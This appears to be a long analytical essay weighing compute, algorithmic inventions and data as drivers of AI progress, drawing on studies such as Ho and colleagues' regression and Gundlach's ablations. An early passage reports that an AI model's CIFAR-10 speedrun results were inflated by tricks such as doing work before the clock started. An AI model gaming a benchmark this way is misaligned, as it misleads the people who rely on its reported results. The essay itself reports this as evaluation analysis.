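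Jordan also measured how the improvements combine. The largest, setting the first layer's weights from the statistics of the training images instead of at random, cut training from 45 epochs to 21. Four more changes to the training method and one to how the network makes its predictions brought the total to 9.9. Most of them saved about the same number of epochs with or without the others. One saved 3 epochs when Jordan added it to the 21-epoch version, and removing it from the final version added 2.9. That is a 1.17-fold improvement in the first case and a 1.29-fold one in the second, so multiplying gains measured separately would understate the combined effect.

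The record has continued to fall, according to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a 2026 post by Fulcrum, which is developing a benchmark for AI research. On one Nvidia A100 chip, a later version of Jordan's method took 2.59 seconds to train, and a method from the company Hiverge took 1.98 seconds. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 then reached 1.83 seconds by starting with smaller images and switching to full-sized ones later. ImageNet speed contests already used that technique, but nobody had applied it to the public CIFAR-10 record. Fable's runs had appeared to improve the time by 22 percent, but after Fulcrum removed tricks such as doing some of the work before the clock started, the best run's improvement was 7.6 percent.

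## The view that more compute drove most language model progress

Erdil and Besiroglu attributed progress in image recognition about equally to algorithms and compute. They later joined a larger team that applied the same method to language models and found that compute contributed more.

Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models, mostly from published papers, and had enough information to use 231 of them. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and their training compute spans more than eight orders of magnitude. All had scores on WikiText (Wikipedia articles) or Penn Treebank (mostly newspaper text), two tests that researchers have used long enough to allow comparisons between old and new models.

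### Putting the year into the scaling law

The team started from DeepMind's scaling law and replaced a model's actual parameters N and training tokens D with "effective" ones that grow with the year of publication Y:

effective N = N × e^(p(Y − Y₀))

effective D = D × e^(q(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year, and p and q are the rates at which newer methods make each parameter and each token more effective. A 2020 model therefore behaves like a 2015 model with more parameters, trained on more text. The main version omits E, the unavoidable loss, because it is hard to estimate well from these data and including it barely changes the result.

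The published fit implies a p of about 0.06 and a q of about 0.9, so effective parameters grow 6 percent a year and effective data grows about 2.5-fold. Because compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows about 2.6-fold a year at fixed training compute. The compute needed to reach a given loss therefore halves in just under nine months. Ho and colleagues report a median of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

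The fit provides only weak evidence for its estimate that nearly all algorithmic progress came from better use of text. Raising one yearly rate in the fit lowers the other, so neither is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own, and only their combined effect is well determined.

The halving time estimate is more robust. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that best predicted models left out of the fitting gave a median of 7.8 months, though with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. They also looked directly for later models that matched the loss of three well-known ones. The compute needed to match GPT-2's loss halved every 6 months, compared with every 7 months for Gopher's and every 15 months for that of Nvidia's Megatron-LM.

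### From a halving time to 22,000-fold

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms. Ho and colleagues start in 2014 because that is the year of the earliest model in their data with known training compute, though later papers often date the gain from 2012. For compute, they use an outside estimate that budgets doubled about every six months, which they convert to a roughly million-fold increase.

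| Source | Growth, 2014–2023 | Doublings | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1,000,000× | 19.9 | 58% |
| Algorithms, including better data | 22,000× | 14.4 | 42% |
| Effective compute | 22 billion× | 34.4 | 100% |

Both growth figures are rough. If compute doubled every six months for nine years, it grew 260,000-fold rather than a million-fold, which would lower its share to 56 percent. The uncertainty about algorithms matters more. Over nine years, a halving time of 14.3 months gives a 190-fold gain, while one of 4.5 months gives a 17-million-fold gain. Compute's share would be 73 percent in the first case and 45 percent in the second, so this calculation alone can't establish that compute contributed more than half.

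Ho and colleagues are themselves cautious about the 22,000-fold figure. They don't observe a saving of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data, and they warn against concluding that anyone could now match a giant model with a tiny one.

Their Shapley results favour compute more clearly. These divide the fall in predicted perplexity between two particular models, and "scaling" covers both more parameters and more text:

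| Comparison | Scaling | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| A simple recurrent network (2012) to an LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| The same recurrent network to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| A transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |

These rows span the full published range for scaling, 60 to 95 percent. Much of the spread comes from the choice of model pairs. In the formula, as in the image recognition study, algorithms improve at a fixed yearly rate. They could therefore contribute only one year of improvement between the 2018 transformer and GPT-2, while OpenAI greatly increased both the size of the model and the amount of text. The 95 percent figure reflects a year of unusually fast scaling and is weak evidence of how productive research was.

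### What the regression misses

Researchers chose which models to build and publish, so the sample isn't random. The regression also can't separate the effect of better text from the effect of using text better, and it leaves out post-training.

The regression is poor at detecting single inventions, as its estimate for the transformer shows. Ho and colleagues added a constant that lowers the loss of every transformer by the same proportion, which they estimated at 4.6 percent. That equals a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7, or about 20 percent of the 22,000-fold gain on a log scale. By contrast, Hernandez and Brown had found that a transformer matched an older translation system with 61 times less compute. The regression may understate the transformer's advantage because it averages over many older architectures and doesn't control for the length of text each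 model could draw on.

With a constant proportion, the gain also can't depend much on scale, and the estimate rises only from 6.6 at 10²² FLOP to 7.2 at 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues also tested formulas in which the scaling exponents change over time, and these fitted about as well as the main one. The data therefore can't show whether new methods save a constant factor of compute or a factor that grows with the compute budget, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues from experiments.

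*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) takes a similar approach with benchmark scores in place of loss. It places models on one capability scale and fits

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k comes from families of models that share a training recipe, and b measures how good each model's methods are. Capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, which fits the view that scaling works. But k differs so much among the three families that the yearly saving from better methods could be anything from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. With training compute growing 5-fold a year, compute's log share would be anywhere from 29 to 100 percent.

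### The search for a "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, make the strongest recent case for compute. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Their regression is

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

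The period term measures progress that all developers share, the developer term measures a company's lasting advantage, and the remainder is specific to each model. Dividing an effect by 0.79 gives the equivalent increase in compute, in powers of ten. The effect of the latest period is 0.69 higher than that of the earliest, so shared progress had the same effect as using 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much compute.

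That progress had already appeared by the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, which has an effect of 0.70. There was no further shared gain in the following nine months. Among the ten major developers alone, the gain is about 2.2-fold and not statistically distinguishable from no gain. Differences between developers are larger. Microsoft's models used compute 60 times as efficiently as small developers' models, and DeepSeek's 2.3 times as efficiently.

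In the headline result, compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. The figures are 77 percent for Llama 2 70B, the best model of the earliest period, and 88 percent for GPT-4.5, the best of the latest. These are shares of a model's level of performance, so they depend on the starting point used to measure it. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if compute is counted from about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but counting from 10²² lowers them to 52 and 81 percent.

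Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 percent of the variation in scores, and shared progress explains between 3 and 10 percent, depending on the sample. These percentages describe differences between models, not the causes of their improvement. If every developer adopted a better optimizer on the same day, all scores would rise but the differences between models would stay the same. Compute explains as much variation as it does partly because it varies so much, with models at the 95th percentile using 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. In a sample of models with equal compute budgets, compute would explain none of the variation, however much extra compute would have helped them.

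For growth over time, the relevant figures are changes from an early model to a late one. Mertens and colleagues give these in log-odds for two pairs:

| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
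| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

(The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.) At the frontier, compute grew nearly 5,000-fold and accounts for more than the entire improvement. The −1.3 is suspicious because it implies that GPT-4.5's compute efficiency relative to OpenAI's other models was less than one-fortieth of Llama 2 70B's relative to Meta's other models.

An overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute would produce the same pattern. OpenAI hasn't published the amount, and Mertens and colleagues use an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news outlet Transformer, implies around 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, and *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts GPT-4.5 at ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, or around 10²⁶ FLOP. With 10²⁶ FLOP and the same coefficients, the model-specific penalty almost disappears, and compute accounts for about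 65 percent of the improvement.

Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without any models whose compute figures came from this source. DeepSeek-V3 is then the best late model, and compute contributes +1.5. The total calculated from the scores is 1.8, so compute's share would be about 80 percent, but the published table has an error, because its parts add up to 1.2 and its printed total is 2.5. Compute probably accounts for most of the growth at the frontier in this period, but the claim that it accounts for all of the growth depends on a guess about one model.

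### Why the answer flips below the frontier

The right-hand column of the table tracks the smallest model from a major developer that scores at least 15 percent. That model's training compute fell 50-fold, or about 8,000-fold if small developers are included. More compute can't explain this drop, because the column holds the score steady and tracks the model that reached it with the least compute. At the frontier, the comparison tracks the highest score, which developers reached largely by using more compute. The two results are compatible because the first measures efficiency gains, while the second mostly reflects how labs gained new capabilities.

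The 50-fold saving also overstates the gains from newer methods, because it leaves out the compute used to train the model that Minitron 4B came from. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and then distilling the original into the smaller version. Training the original on 8 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than it took to train Google's Flan-UL2.

### When training compute stalled

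The hardest fact to reconcile with this view is that GPT-5 was probably the first model in OpenAI's series to use less training compute than its predecessor, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than 3 times its compute. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing 5-fold a year, which would have meant a 56-fold increase over that period, but the largest models were often not the best ones.

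Language models have kept improving even without more pretraining compute. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which GPT-4 scores 126, GPT-4.5 scores 138 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4.5 came almost two years after GPT-4 and used about ten times as much pretraining compute. GPT-5 gained another 12 points only five months later, with less compute than GPT-4.5. The best scores on the index rose 6 points a year until September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Since then, the best scores have risen 14 points a year.

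Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, so they can't address this. When the ten excluded models are added back, compute accounts for less of the progress at the frontier but remains the largest factor.

Defenders of the compute view reply that pretraining never stopped working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* fits a trend to eight Llama 3 models, whose methods should be similar because Meta released them all within eight months, and finds that GPT-4.5 scored at least as well as the trend predicts for its size. Epoch AI explains that labs turned to post-training because they had been spending about 100 times as much compute on pretraining. Tripling post-training compute therefore added little to the total, and with the new reasoning techniques it helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute.

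This explains the stall well, but it also implies a large gain from better methods. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a lab cut pretraining compute about 10-fold without losing performance. Part of the improvement may still depend on compute that training totals leave out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speedup on three of four measures, mainly in mathematics and programming, and notes that reasoning models arrived together with heavier reinforcement learning and more compute per answer.

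Developers could scale up post-training without greatly increasing total training compute only for a short time. If post-training compute starts at a hundredth of pretraining compute and grows 10-fold every four months, which is one estimate of its pace, it catches up in eight months. After that, tripling it roughly doubles the total. Epoch AI therefore expected in 2025 that growth in training compute would resume. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests that this may have happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose jump in performance in 2026 might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute.

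A broader reply is that labs also use compute for experiments. If labs find better algorithms through these experiments, some algorithmic progress is itself a product of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even as the final training run for its flagship model shrank.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks (range 1.1 to 2.9 times). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup, and tentatively attributes 80 percent of it to AI assistance.

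Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. One model used in the argument makes software progress proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI tools double researchers' output, progress becomes only 1.46 times as fast. It becomes twice as fast if the company also doubles its research compute. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do so, since extra ideas are of little use without the chips to test them. Outsiders can't easily check either account. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

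## The view that a few changes account for most algorithmic gains

Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms comes from a yearly trend, which doesn't identify the inventions behind it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to account for the gain by adding up the savings from individual inventions. Gundlach's team measured how much compute various inventions save in a small language model, and used published estimates for some that were hard to test. Together, these inventions reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

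The team's explanation is that two changes save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones: the move from LSTMs to transformers, and a correction to how labs split a compute budget between parameters and training text.

### What each component contributes

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) updates a memory of fixed size after each token, so whatever it retains of the earlier text has to fit in that memory. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token within its reach and uses attention to find the ones that help it predict the next. Since Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, developers have also changed many of its smaller parts:

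- The optimizer adjusts the weights. Unlike Adam and its variant AdamW, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one step size for all of them.
- Normalization rescales the numbers inside the network so that they don't explode or vanish on their way through many layers.
- Positional encoding tells the model where each token stands, because attention by itself ignores word order.
- A mixture of experts replaces part of each layer with many small sub-networks, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The model gains parameters without doing more arithmetic per token.

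For the ablations, the team trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time and compared the compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67× |
| Rotary positional encoding instead of the original kind | 1.44× |
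| SwiGLU instead of GeLU (the function between matrix multiplications) | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization, instead of LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Different schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05× |

The target was a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached. That loss corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 200 equally likely tokens, so the test can miss changes that help only more capable models. The team used passages of 128 tokens and expects the benefit of rotary encoding to depend on passage length. Some changes also have benefits that compute savings don't measure. RMSNorm, for instance, makes training more stable.

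### Gains that don't multiply

The team also built a "Retro Transformer", which reverts the activation function, normalization, positional encoding and learning-rate schedule to early versions all at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern design would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro Transformer, but the team measured only 1.33 times. When the team compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, multiplying the separate gains predicted a gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times.

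These two results are really one, because the 21.7 already contains the 3.55. Replacing it with 1.33 removes nearly the whole discrepancy.

The team compares the effect to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in a Model T. An old component performs worse in a new system because of the mismatch as well as its age, so swapping components one at a time overstates how much each contributed.

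Multiplying separate gains is an unreliable way to estimate the total, but the size of the error is uncertain and isn't always a factor of nearly three. The team gets 1.33 from curves fitted across many model sizes, but using individual training runs it gets 2.7, which isn't very far below 3.55. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) combined layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention in a model with about 50 million parameters. They measured a gain of 3.48, while the separate gains multiply to 3.65. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiments, one change saved proportionally more when combined with others.

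### Do newer optimizers do better?

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compared ten carefully tuned optimizers on much larger models than these, with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. New optimizers are often claimed to train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest in the comparison, including Muon and SOAP, treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting each weight separately. They were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. Ma also warns against comparing optimizers partway through training, because their ranking can still change.

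*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found no such decline. The optimizers Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept an advantage of about 1.4-fold from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This depended on adjusting two settings, learning rate and weight decay, by particular rules as the models grew. With a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's advantage in the largest model dropped below 1.1-fold, which may be why it shrank in Ma's tests.

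Neither study supports a twofold gain at these sizes, although Muon and similar optimizers might do better with the large batches that labs use. Training compute for leading models grows 1.4-fold in about two and a half months.

The older switch from SGD to AdamW also looks like a constant gain, since models trained with either improved at nearly the same rate as compute grew. But Gundlach's team found SGD nearly impossible to scale with batches of more than 128 passages. Large runs need big batches to keep thousands of chips busy, so AdamW's gain in those runs may be larger than 1.67x.

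### Why the transformer's advantage grows

To test whether gains change with scale, the team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. It fitted a power law to the best loss that each design reached for a given amount of compute. With E set to 1.9, the results in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* are:

LSTM: L − E = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Modern transformer: L − E = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

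Two models match when these are equal. If the LSTM uses compute C₁ and the transformer C₂, then

39.7 × C₁^(−0.067) = 86.2 × C₂^(−0.093)

C₁ = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.067) × C₂^(0.093/0.067)

Dividing both sides by C₂ gives the transformer's compute-equivalent gain:

C₁/C₂ = constant × C₂^0.39

Because the transformer's exponent is larger, it needs less extra compute than the LSTM for each further improvement. Lowering the loss from 3.4 above E to 2.5 above E requires about 27 times as much compute for a transformer and about 98 times as much for an LSTM, so the gap between them should grow 3.6-fold. The reported gaps at these two levels are 7.9 and 29, a 3.7-fold increase.

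The gap of 29 already seems to need some extrapolation. The largest LSTM used about 10¹⁷ FLOP in training by the usual formula (C = 6ND), but on the fitted curve an LSTM would need around 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach the lower loss.

The Retro Transformer's exponent is 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093, and the team concludes that the post-2017 changes give about the same gain at every scale. That is a reasonable approximation, but small differences in the exponent build up over a long extrapolation. If the fitted exponents hold, the modern design's advantage over the retro one would roughly double between 10¹⁵ FLOP and the compute budgets of 2023.

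### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws implied that a lab with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.4 times as big and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that both should grow about 3.2-fold, and they used this rule to choose the size of their Chinchilla model. Later work traced the error in the Kaplan rule to small experiments, a parameter count that left out the weights for representing tokens, and a warm-up period at the start of training that was the same length for runs of every size.

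In terms of training compute, the earlier rule was

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

Gundlach's team put these values into DeepMind's scaling law and calculated how much less compute a lab would need to reach the same loss with the best split. Their formula gives these gains:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from correcting the split |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.5× |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0× |
| 10²¹ | 1.8× |
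| 10²³ | 7.3× |

At around 10¹⁹ FLOP, the two rules recommend nearly the same split between model size and training text. Above that, Kaplan's rule makes models too big for their training text, and it wastes more compute as the budget grows.

Unlike the move to transformers, this correction leaves the network and the exponents of its scaling law unchanged. Over this range, the gain doesn't follow a single power of compute. It would approach a single power, roughly C^0.5, only if a lab kept following the old rule at ever larger budgets and the shortage of text came to dominate its loss. Once a lab has corrected the split, it can gain nothing more from this change.

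In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the mistake lasted until 2022 because it cost little before training runs became huge, and because finding it required a series of expensive runs.

The calculation uses DeepMind's published constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. With the corrected constants, the gain at the team's 2023 compute level of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would be about 2.4 instead of 3.7. The calculation also assumes that labs followed Kaplan's rule, but for many models it is unclear whether they did.

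### Rebuilding the total

At that compute level, the team's extrapolations give the following account of the 22,000-fold gain:

| Change | Gain | Log share of the explained gain | Log share of the 22,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's split | 352× | 72% | 59% |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% | 13% |
| Everything else included | 2.6× | 12% | 10% |
| Unexplained | 6.5× | – | 19% |

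The first three gains multiply to about 3,360, and the first two make up 88 percent of that on a log scale. The 2.6 is roughly the Retro Transformer's 1.33 multiplied by an estimated gain of 2 from mixtures of experts. The team left better data and better tokenizers out of this total because the estimates for them were too uncertain.

The corrected scaling-law constants would barely affect the conclusion. The team calculated the 352 by dividing the gain for a transformer with the best split, about 1,300, by the benefit of that split. If that benefit is smaller, the transformer's share is larger and the total stays the same.

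The choice of compute level matters much more. The figure of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP follows a trend among notable models, and GPT-4 probably used around a thousand times as much. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the same fitted curves would give a total of about 30,000 instead of 3,360. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the team puts the total at only about 20, less than the 32-fold improvement from ten years of Moore's law.

Much of the total gain appeared after the transformer was invented. The team estimates that the transformer already had about a 77-fold gain over the LSTM at 2017 compute budgets, and that by 2023 the gain was about 1,300-fold for a transformer with the best split of compute. Labs got the extra 17-fold gain, which is 35 percent of the explained gain on a log scale, by using more compute and splitting it properly. Calling all of this "algorithmic" is defensible, since more compute would have done less for LSTMs,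 but a lab that kept its 2017 budget would not have gotten the extra gain.

### Progress relative to what?

Gains that grow with compute also make the rate of progress depend on the baseline. Suppose a lab trains the same kind of transformer every year with the same methods, but uses 4.1 times as much compute as the year before, the growth rate the team uses. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by a factor of 4.1^0.39, or about 1.7, each year, even though it is no more efficient than the previous year's transformer would be at the same compute budget.

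*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates yearly growth of either 63 percent or zero for the same mixture-of-experts transformers, depending on the baseline. With a baseline of transformers that still follow Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and data, the corrected split alone would more than double the gain between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP.

None of these rates is wrong. Comparing transformers with LSTMs shows how much worse off the field would be without the transformer, but the gap between them can keep growing for years after researchers have stopped inventing anything. Finding out whether researchers are still improving their methods requires comparing new models with other recent ones at the same compute.

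Forethought cites two studies against the figure of zero. One estimates that mixtures of experts bring a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other estimates a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP. They can't both be right, since the larger gain is for a compute budget a hundred times smaller, but both are far above the 2-fold gain in the total from Gundlach's team. A 7-fold gain would raise that total to almost 12,000-fold and leave less than a factor of 2 unexplained. However, the team considers newer ways of scaling the number of experts to fall outside its study period, which ends in 2023, so they may not help explain the 22,000-fold gain.

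### An earlier version of the idea

Sanderson and colleagues had already proposed in 2025 that the biggest advances depend on scale. They call an advance compute-dependent if it helps little, or even hurts, in small runs but helps a lot in large ones. Their examples are the transformer, with an estimated gain of 20 to 50, mixtures of experts (7 to 11) and sparse attention (4.8 to 7), which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. They call rotary encoding and layer normalization, with gains of about 1.7 each, compute-independent because they help at every scale.

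*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a summary by one of the co-authors, credits compute-dependent advances with perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain. On a log scale, their share in the published estimates is 86 to 89 percent, close to the 88 percent that Gundlach's team attributes to its two changes.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates are crude and the lists differ. The lower figure for the transformer comes from a translation test, in which the transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and did at least as well as the best earlier model, which used 7.7 × 10¹⁹. The upper figure for mixtures of experts comes from comparing the chip-hours needed to train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so it also includes the effects of every other difference between the two models, including their data.

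Sanderson and colleagues also ran experiments on two sizes of model:

| Change | Gain, about 50 million parameters | Gain, about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | 3.48× | 1.80× |

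These results don't support the classification very well. The supposedly compute-independent changes lost about half their combined benefit in the larger model. The two compute-dependent changes did improve with size, but their figures for the larger model contradict the rest of the table, where both reached a lower loss than the unmodified model in the same number of steps. By the paper's definition, that means a gain of at least 1. The two model sizes also differ only about twofold, and each run lasted a twelfth of the steps of full training.

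Multi-query attention is also an odd test case. It saves memory when a model is in use by making parts of the attention mechanism share stored information. A reader of Josephson's essay objected that nobody designed it to lower the loss. The reader also pointed out that researchers originally found the transformer, mixtures of experts and multi-query attention in runs of about 10¹⁹ FLOP or less, around a ten-millionth the size of the largest runs.

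An advantage that grows with scale can still be obvious in a small test. In the experiments by Gundlach's team, the transformer was already about eight times as efficient as the LSTM in runs of around 10¹⁵ FLOP. Their curves suggest that the LSTM would be more efficient only below about 10¹³ FLOP. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much better than the evidence that it was ever hard to see in small runs.

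### Why did the regression find only 7.2?

Gundlach's team writes that Ho and colleagues attribute a 60-fold gain to the transformer, and treats this as support for its own estimate of 77-fold. But Ho and colleagues estimate a 7.2-fold gain. The 60-fold figure may come from Hernandez and Brown, who found a 61-fold saving in translation. The two teams' estimates differ by a factor of about 10 at 2017 budgets and 50 at 2023 budgets.

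The regression gives all 103 transformers in its sample the same percentage advantage in loss. If the transformer's real gain grew from 77 to 352 as budgets rose, the regression would count much of that growth in the yearly trend, as if it came from a series of new inventions.

Later models usually had larger compute budgets, so the regression can't separate the effect of algorithmic progress from that of compute well. In principle it could, because, as one of Byrnes's readers noted, the sample contains many models from after 2018 with different dates and budgets. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the regression should find no algorithmic progress.

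That doesn't explain why the regression's estimate is already far below 77 for 2017. The comparison group is probably part of the reason. The team's LSTM is a generic version that would have been available in 2012, while the non-transformers in the regression include later, stronger designs, which make the transformer's advantage look smaller. The two studies also used different text, and a large extrapolation from small runs could have produced too high a figure.

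### How far can small experiments reach?

The largest runs by Gundlach's team used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so to calculate the total for 2023 the team had to extend the fitted curves by about five powers of ten. The team tested how the total changes if the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents is 25 percent smaller or larger. With the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, inside the range of the experiments, the total varies from 485 to 35,860. If the exponent changes and nothing else is adjusted, the total varies from 17 to 2.16 million. This second test is less informative because it also changes the losses the team measured directly.

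The evidence for a large, growing gap is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence for the figure of 3,360 is weak. The first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave 6,930, which still appears in the abstract on the website of the machine learning conference ICML. The 3,360 figure also gets little support from being within a factor of 6.5 of the earlier estimate, because Ho and colleagues' uncertainty about the halving time allows totals that differ more than 10,000-fold.

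The two main changes' share of the total gain is more certain than the size of that total. They account for most of the explained gain in every version of the sensitivity test. If the total were a factor of 485 and the other changes still contributed a factor of 2.6, the two would account for about 85 percent of the total on a log scale.

A more serious worry is that the LSTM may have had worse settings than the transformer. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each design, found that a two-layer LSTM did worse than a one-layer version, and removed dropout, an old technique that had been holding the LSTM back. But researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Muon's advantage almost disappeared in large models when the settings followed the wrong rule, and a similar mistake could make an LSTM's curve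 look too flat. The LSTM also learned from errors traced back over only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could use all 128.

The short passages could also have had the opposite effect, because longer texts should favour the transformer. It can look back at any earlier token, whereas an LSTM has to compress all of them into its memory. The transformer's exponent of 0.093 is at least consistent with another study of transformers, which used the same tokenizer and similar data and found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106.

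The experiments also leave out many inventions. Another of Byrnes's readers listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that the team didn't test, such as predicting several tokens at once and compressing stored attention data. Gundlach replied that these fall outside the period under study. Byrnes accepts the paper's main argument and guesses that, apart from the transformer, better architectures, optimizers and settings have brought at most about a tenfold gain since 2018, or roughly 30 percent a year.

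Byrnes also noticed that the listed changes in the first version of the paper explained nearly all of the 22,000, which left no room for methods that let models read longer texts. Those methods lower the loss, but the experiments did not include them. The revised total leaves more room. The unexplained factor of 6.5 is 19 percent of the 22,000 on a log scale, and Ho and colleagues thought the gain from longer contexts could be 10 to 60 percent as large as the whole yearly gain. Longer contexts alone could therefore account for the unexplained factor.

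Anson Ho, who led the regression study, largely accepts the criticism of it. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. Ho's best guess is that improvements in all kinds of software have recently raised efficiency 10-fold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but the two models' designs don't seem different enough for that. A few changes that become more valuable with scale would help to explain such a large gain.

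Ho still doesn't want to rely heavily on one paper, because the extrapolation is very long and the way gains depend on scale might itself change at larger scales. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good in small runs but disappoint in large ones. The paper's growth rate of a little over 2-fold a year is also far below Ho's guess of 10-fold, although the two cover different periods and kinds of progress.

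Ho's most important objection is that recent models kept improving during a year when training compute grew little. An old invention that becomes more valuable with scale can't explain that improvement. Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause, and Gundlach's team ran no experiments on data.

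## The view that better data drove most of the gains

Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models, had already gone further than Ho, arguing in 2025 that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is improvement in the text that models learn from. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats this as a real possibility and concedes that "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer.

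In the comment *Fwiw it’s unclear to me whether epoch’s methodology would make this mistake*, Byrnes says everyone agrees that newer models do much better with the same compute, partly because of better data and partly because of better algorithms. The dispute is about how much each contributed.

### Millidge's argument

According to Millidge, labs have moved from training on nearly unfiltered web pages to training on text that teaches the skills they want. They filter some of this text from the web and have other models write some of it (synthetic data). They also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions with worked answers, or to help build practice environments for reinforcement learning. Millidge thinks few recent changes to networks or training methods have mattered nearly as much, and that reinforcement learning is the main exception.

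The main example compares Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025. Millidge says that their designs are practically identical, and that Qwen3 does far better because it was trained on more text, which was much closer to the maths, code and exam questions used to test models. This is weak evidence because a larger training set also means more training compute, and the two models had different post-training. Millidge admits that he bases the argument on experience in the field and offers no detailed evidence for it.

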